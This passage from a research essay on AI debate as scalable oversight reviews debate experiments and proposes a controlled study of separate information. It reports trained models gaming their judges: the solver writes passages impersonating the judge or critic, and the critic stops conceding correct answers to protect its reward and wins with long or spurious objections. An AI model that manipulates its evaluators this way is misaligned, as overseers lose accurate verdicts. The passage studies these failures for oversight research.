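With GPT-4o-mini and Llama, the collaborative protocol scored 2.5 points higher than GPT-4o-mini alone. When the much weaker Mistral-Small replaced Llama, the protocol scored 79.4, less than GPT-4o-mini alone. Llama, however, scored 79.8 with Mistral-Small, up from 77.3 alone. So a second model's different answers sometimes helped, even when that model was much weaker, but the gains were small.

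Competitive debate's failure here should caution anyone who rejects premise 5 because opposed debaters can inform a judge. The debaters misread the task's requirements in their own favour and made overconfident claims. They did badly partly because they debated every item, including those on which both models had given the same answer. Skipping those items brings the debate closer to sincere disagreement, and it improved the results, but competitive debate still scored below collaboration for every pair. In the search for consensus, when the models disagreed, which one gave way had little to do with which was right.

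The judge in these experiments was one of the debaters rather than a weaker outsider. Competition made much less difference when Llama was the judge, with a score of 80.2 in a single run. The collaborative protocol also checked that quotations were exact, so we can't tell how much of its advantage comes from instructing the debaters to cooperate and how much from checkable evidence.

### Training debaters to win

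The 2018 proposal was to train the debaters, but in the experiments described so far they followed instructions instead. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters for the hidden-story task in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Judges became more accurate, whereas an earlier attempt in 2023 had not significantly improved their accuracy.

In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, Alice solves mathematics problems, Bob criticises her solutions, and the judge sees the whole problem. The experiment tests whether a weak judge stays useful while a stronger model learns to get its approval. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without him. It reached 77.3% when the researchers replaced the judge with the correct answers, so Bob recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the weak judge. After the peak, accuracy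 stayed near its highest level with Bob but declined without him. This matters more than the small difference between the peaks, because in most real tasks nobody could see when the peak had passed.

Without an opponent, Alice learned to write passages in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such passages. These solutions were far from the honest report assumed in the step to conclusion 6.

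The debaters also stopped being sincere during training. Early on, Bob often conceded that a solution was right. By the end he rarely did, whatever his instructions, because agreeing lowered his reward. A transcript from late in training is therefore poor evidence of Bob's opinion, and premise 3, that the debaters' opinions become common knowledge, fails. The judge could still use Bob's objections, since many pointed to steps that Alice had skipped.

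Kenton and colleagues also measured how much of a debater's knowledge reaches the judge. In one set of runs, they rewarded Bob for classifying frozen solutions correctly, and in another, for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. Bob learned to classify the solutions reasonably well but made slow progress at convincing the judge. So a debater may be able to recognize the correct answer, and be trained to convince the judge of it, but still fail to do so.

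A third turn, in which Alice rebuts Bob, made no difference with the standard judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to fifty words, the rebuttal brought Alice's accuracy almost back to the level she reached with Bob and the standard judge. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals add nothing. The results may differ because their debaters were untrained and their weakest judges did not check what they read.

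Bob also exploited the judge, winning almost every debate with long critiques until the researchers limited their length. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent 2026 experiment with easier mathematics problems and a different model. The solver again became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A rising share of correct solutions therefore doesn't show that the judge is learning from the debate. The solver may improve because a good solution is still its best chance of winning, even while the verdicts get worse. Both experiments used problems with known answers, and a judge may find a spurious objection harder to dismiss when the answer is a matter of opinion.

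### An experiment on separate information

These experiments vary the judge's information, the debaters' ability and the rewards. An experiment to learn what sincere disagreement contributes would have to vary what each debater knows and keep everything else fixed. The debaters could be two copies of one model, since they have the same ability and are as close to sharing a common prior as language models can be.

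The researchers would write yes-or-no questions about invented events, so that no model could remember the answer, and put the evidence for each question into two files. For half the questions, each file would hold three independent clues, each pointing to the right answer 70% of the time. For the other half, each file would hold one of two facts, and the answer would depend on whether the facts match, as with the two fair coins. The judge would see neither file. A random draw would decide who reads what, and an ideal judge listening to honest debaters would then reach these accuracies:

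| Who reads what | Independent clues | Two facts that must match |
|---|---|---|
| One system, one file | 78% | 50% |
| Two copies, the same file | 78% | 50% |
| Two copies, a different file each | 84% | 100% |
| One system, both files | 84% | 100% |
| Two copies, both files | 84% | 100% |

If the argument against debate is right, a second copy that has read the same material adds nothing, so the first two rows should match, and so should the last two. If the second copy raised accuracy in either comparison, the gain would have to come from its arguments or from a better search through the evidence, because it has no information of its own. Each copy reads the same amount in the second and third rows, so the difference between them would measure the value of separate information. The difference between the third and fourth rows would measure how much the judge loses when the evidence has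 to pass through a conversation.

Before the debate, each copy would privately state a probability and be rewarded only for accuracy. Copies with different sets of clues should lean opposite ways on 34% of the questions, and copies with the same clues almost never. Because the random draw creates these disagreements, the researchers could compare debates with and without them on the same questions. In ordinary data, models disagree more often on hard questions, which distorts any such comparison. Asking for a second private probability after the debate would show whether the disagreement lasted, which would test premise 4.

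In half of the debates, each copy would argue for the answer it thinks is more likely, and in the other half the researchers would assign the sides. If premise 5 were true, judges would gain nothing from assigned debates between copies that privately agree. The debaters should be able to quote from their files in some debates but only make assertions in others, because assigning opposing sides should lose its value when the judge cannot check a claim.

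The questions with two matching facts would need few judges, because the predicted results, 50% and 100%, are far apart. For the questions with independent clues, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 78% and 84% would require about 860 separate judgements in each row. That is more than nine times the number of people who judged debates one at a time in Carro and colleagues' main comparison.
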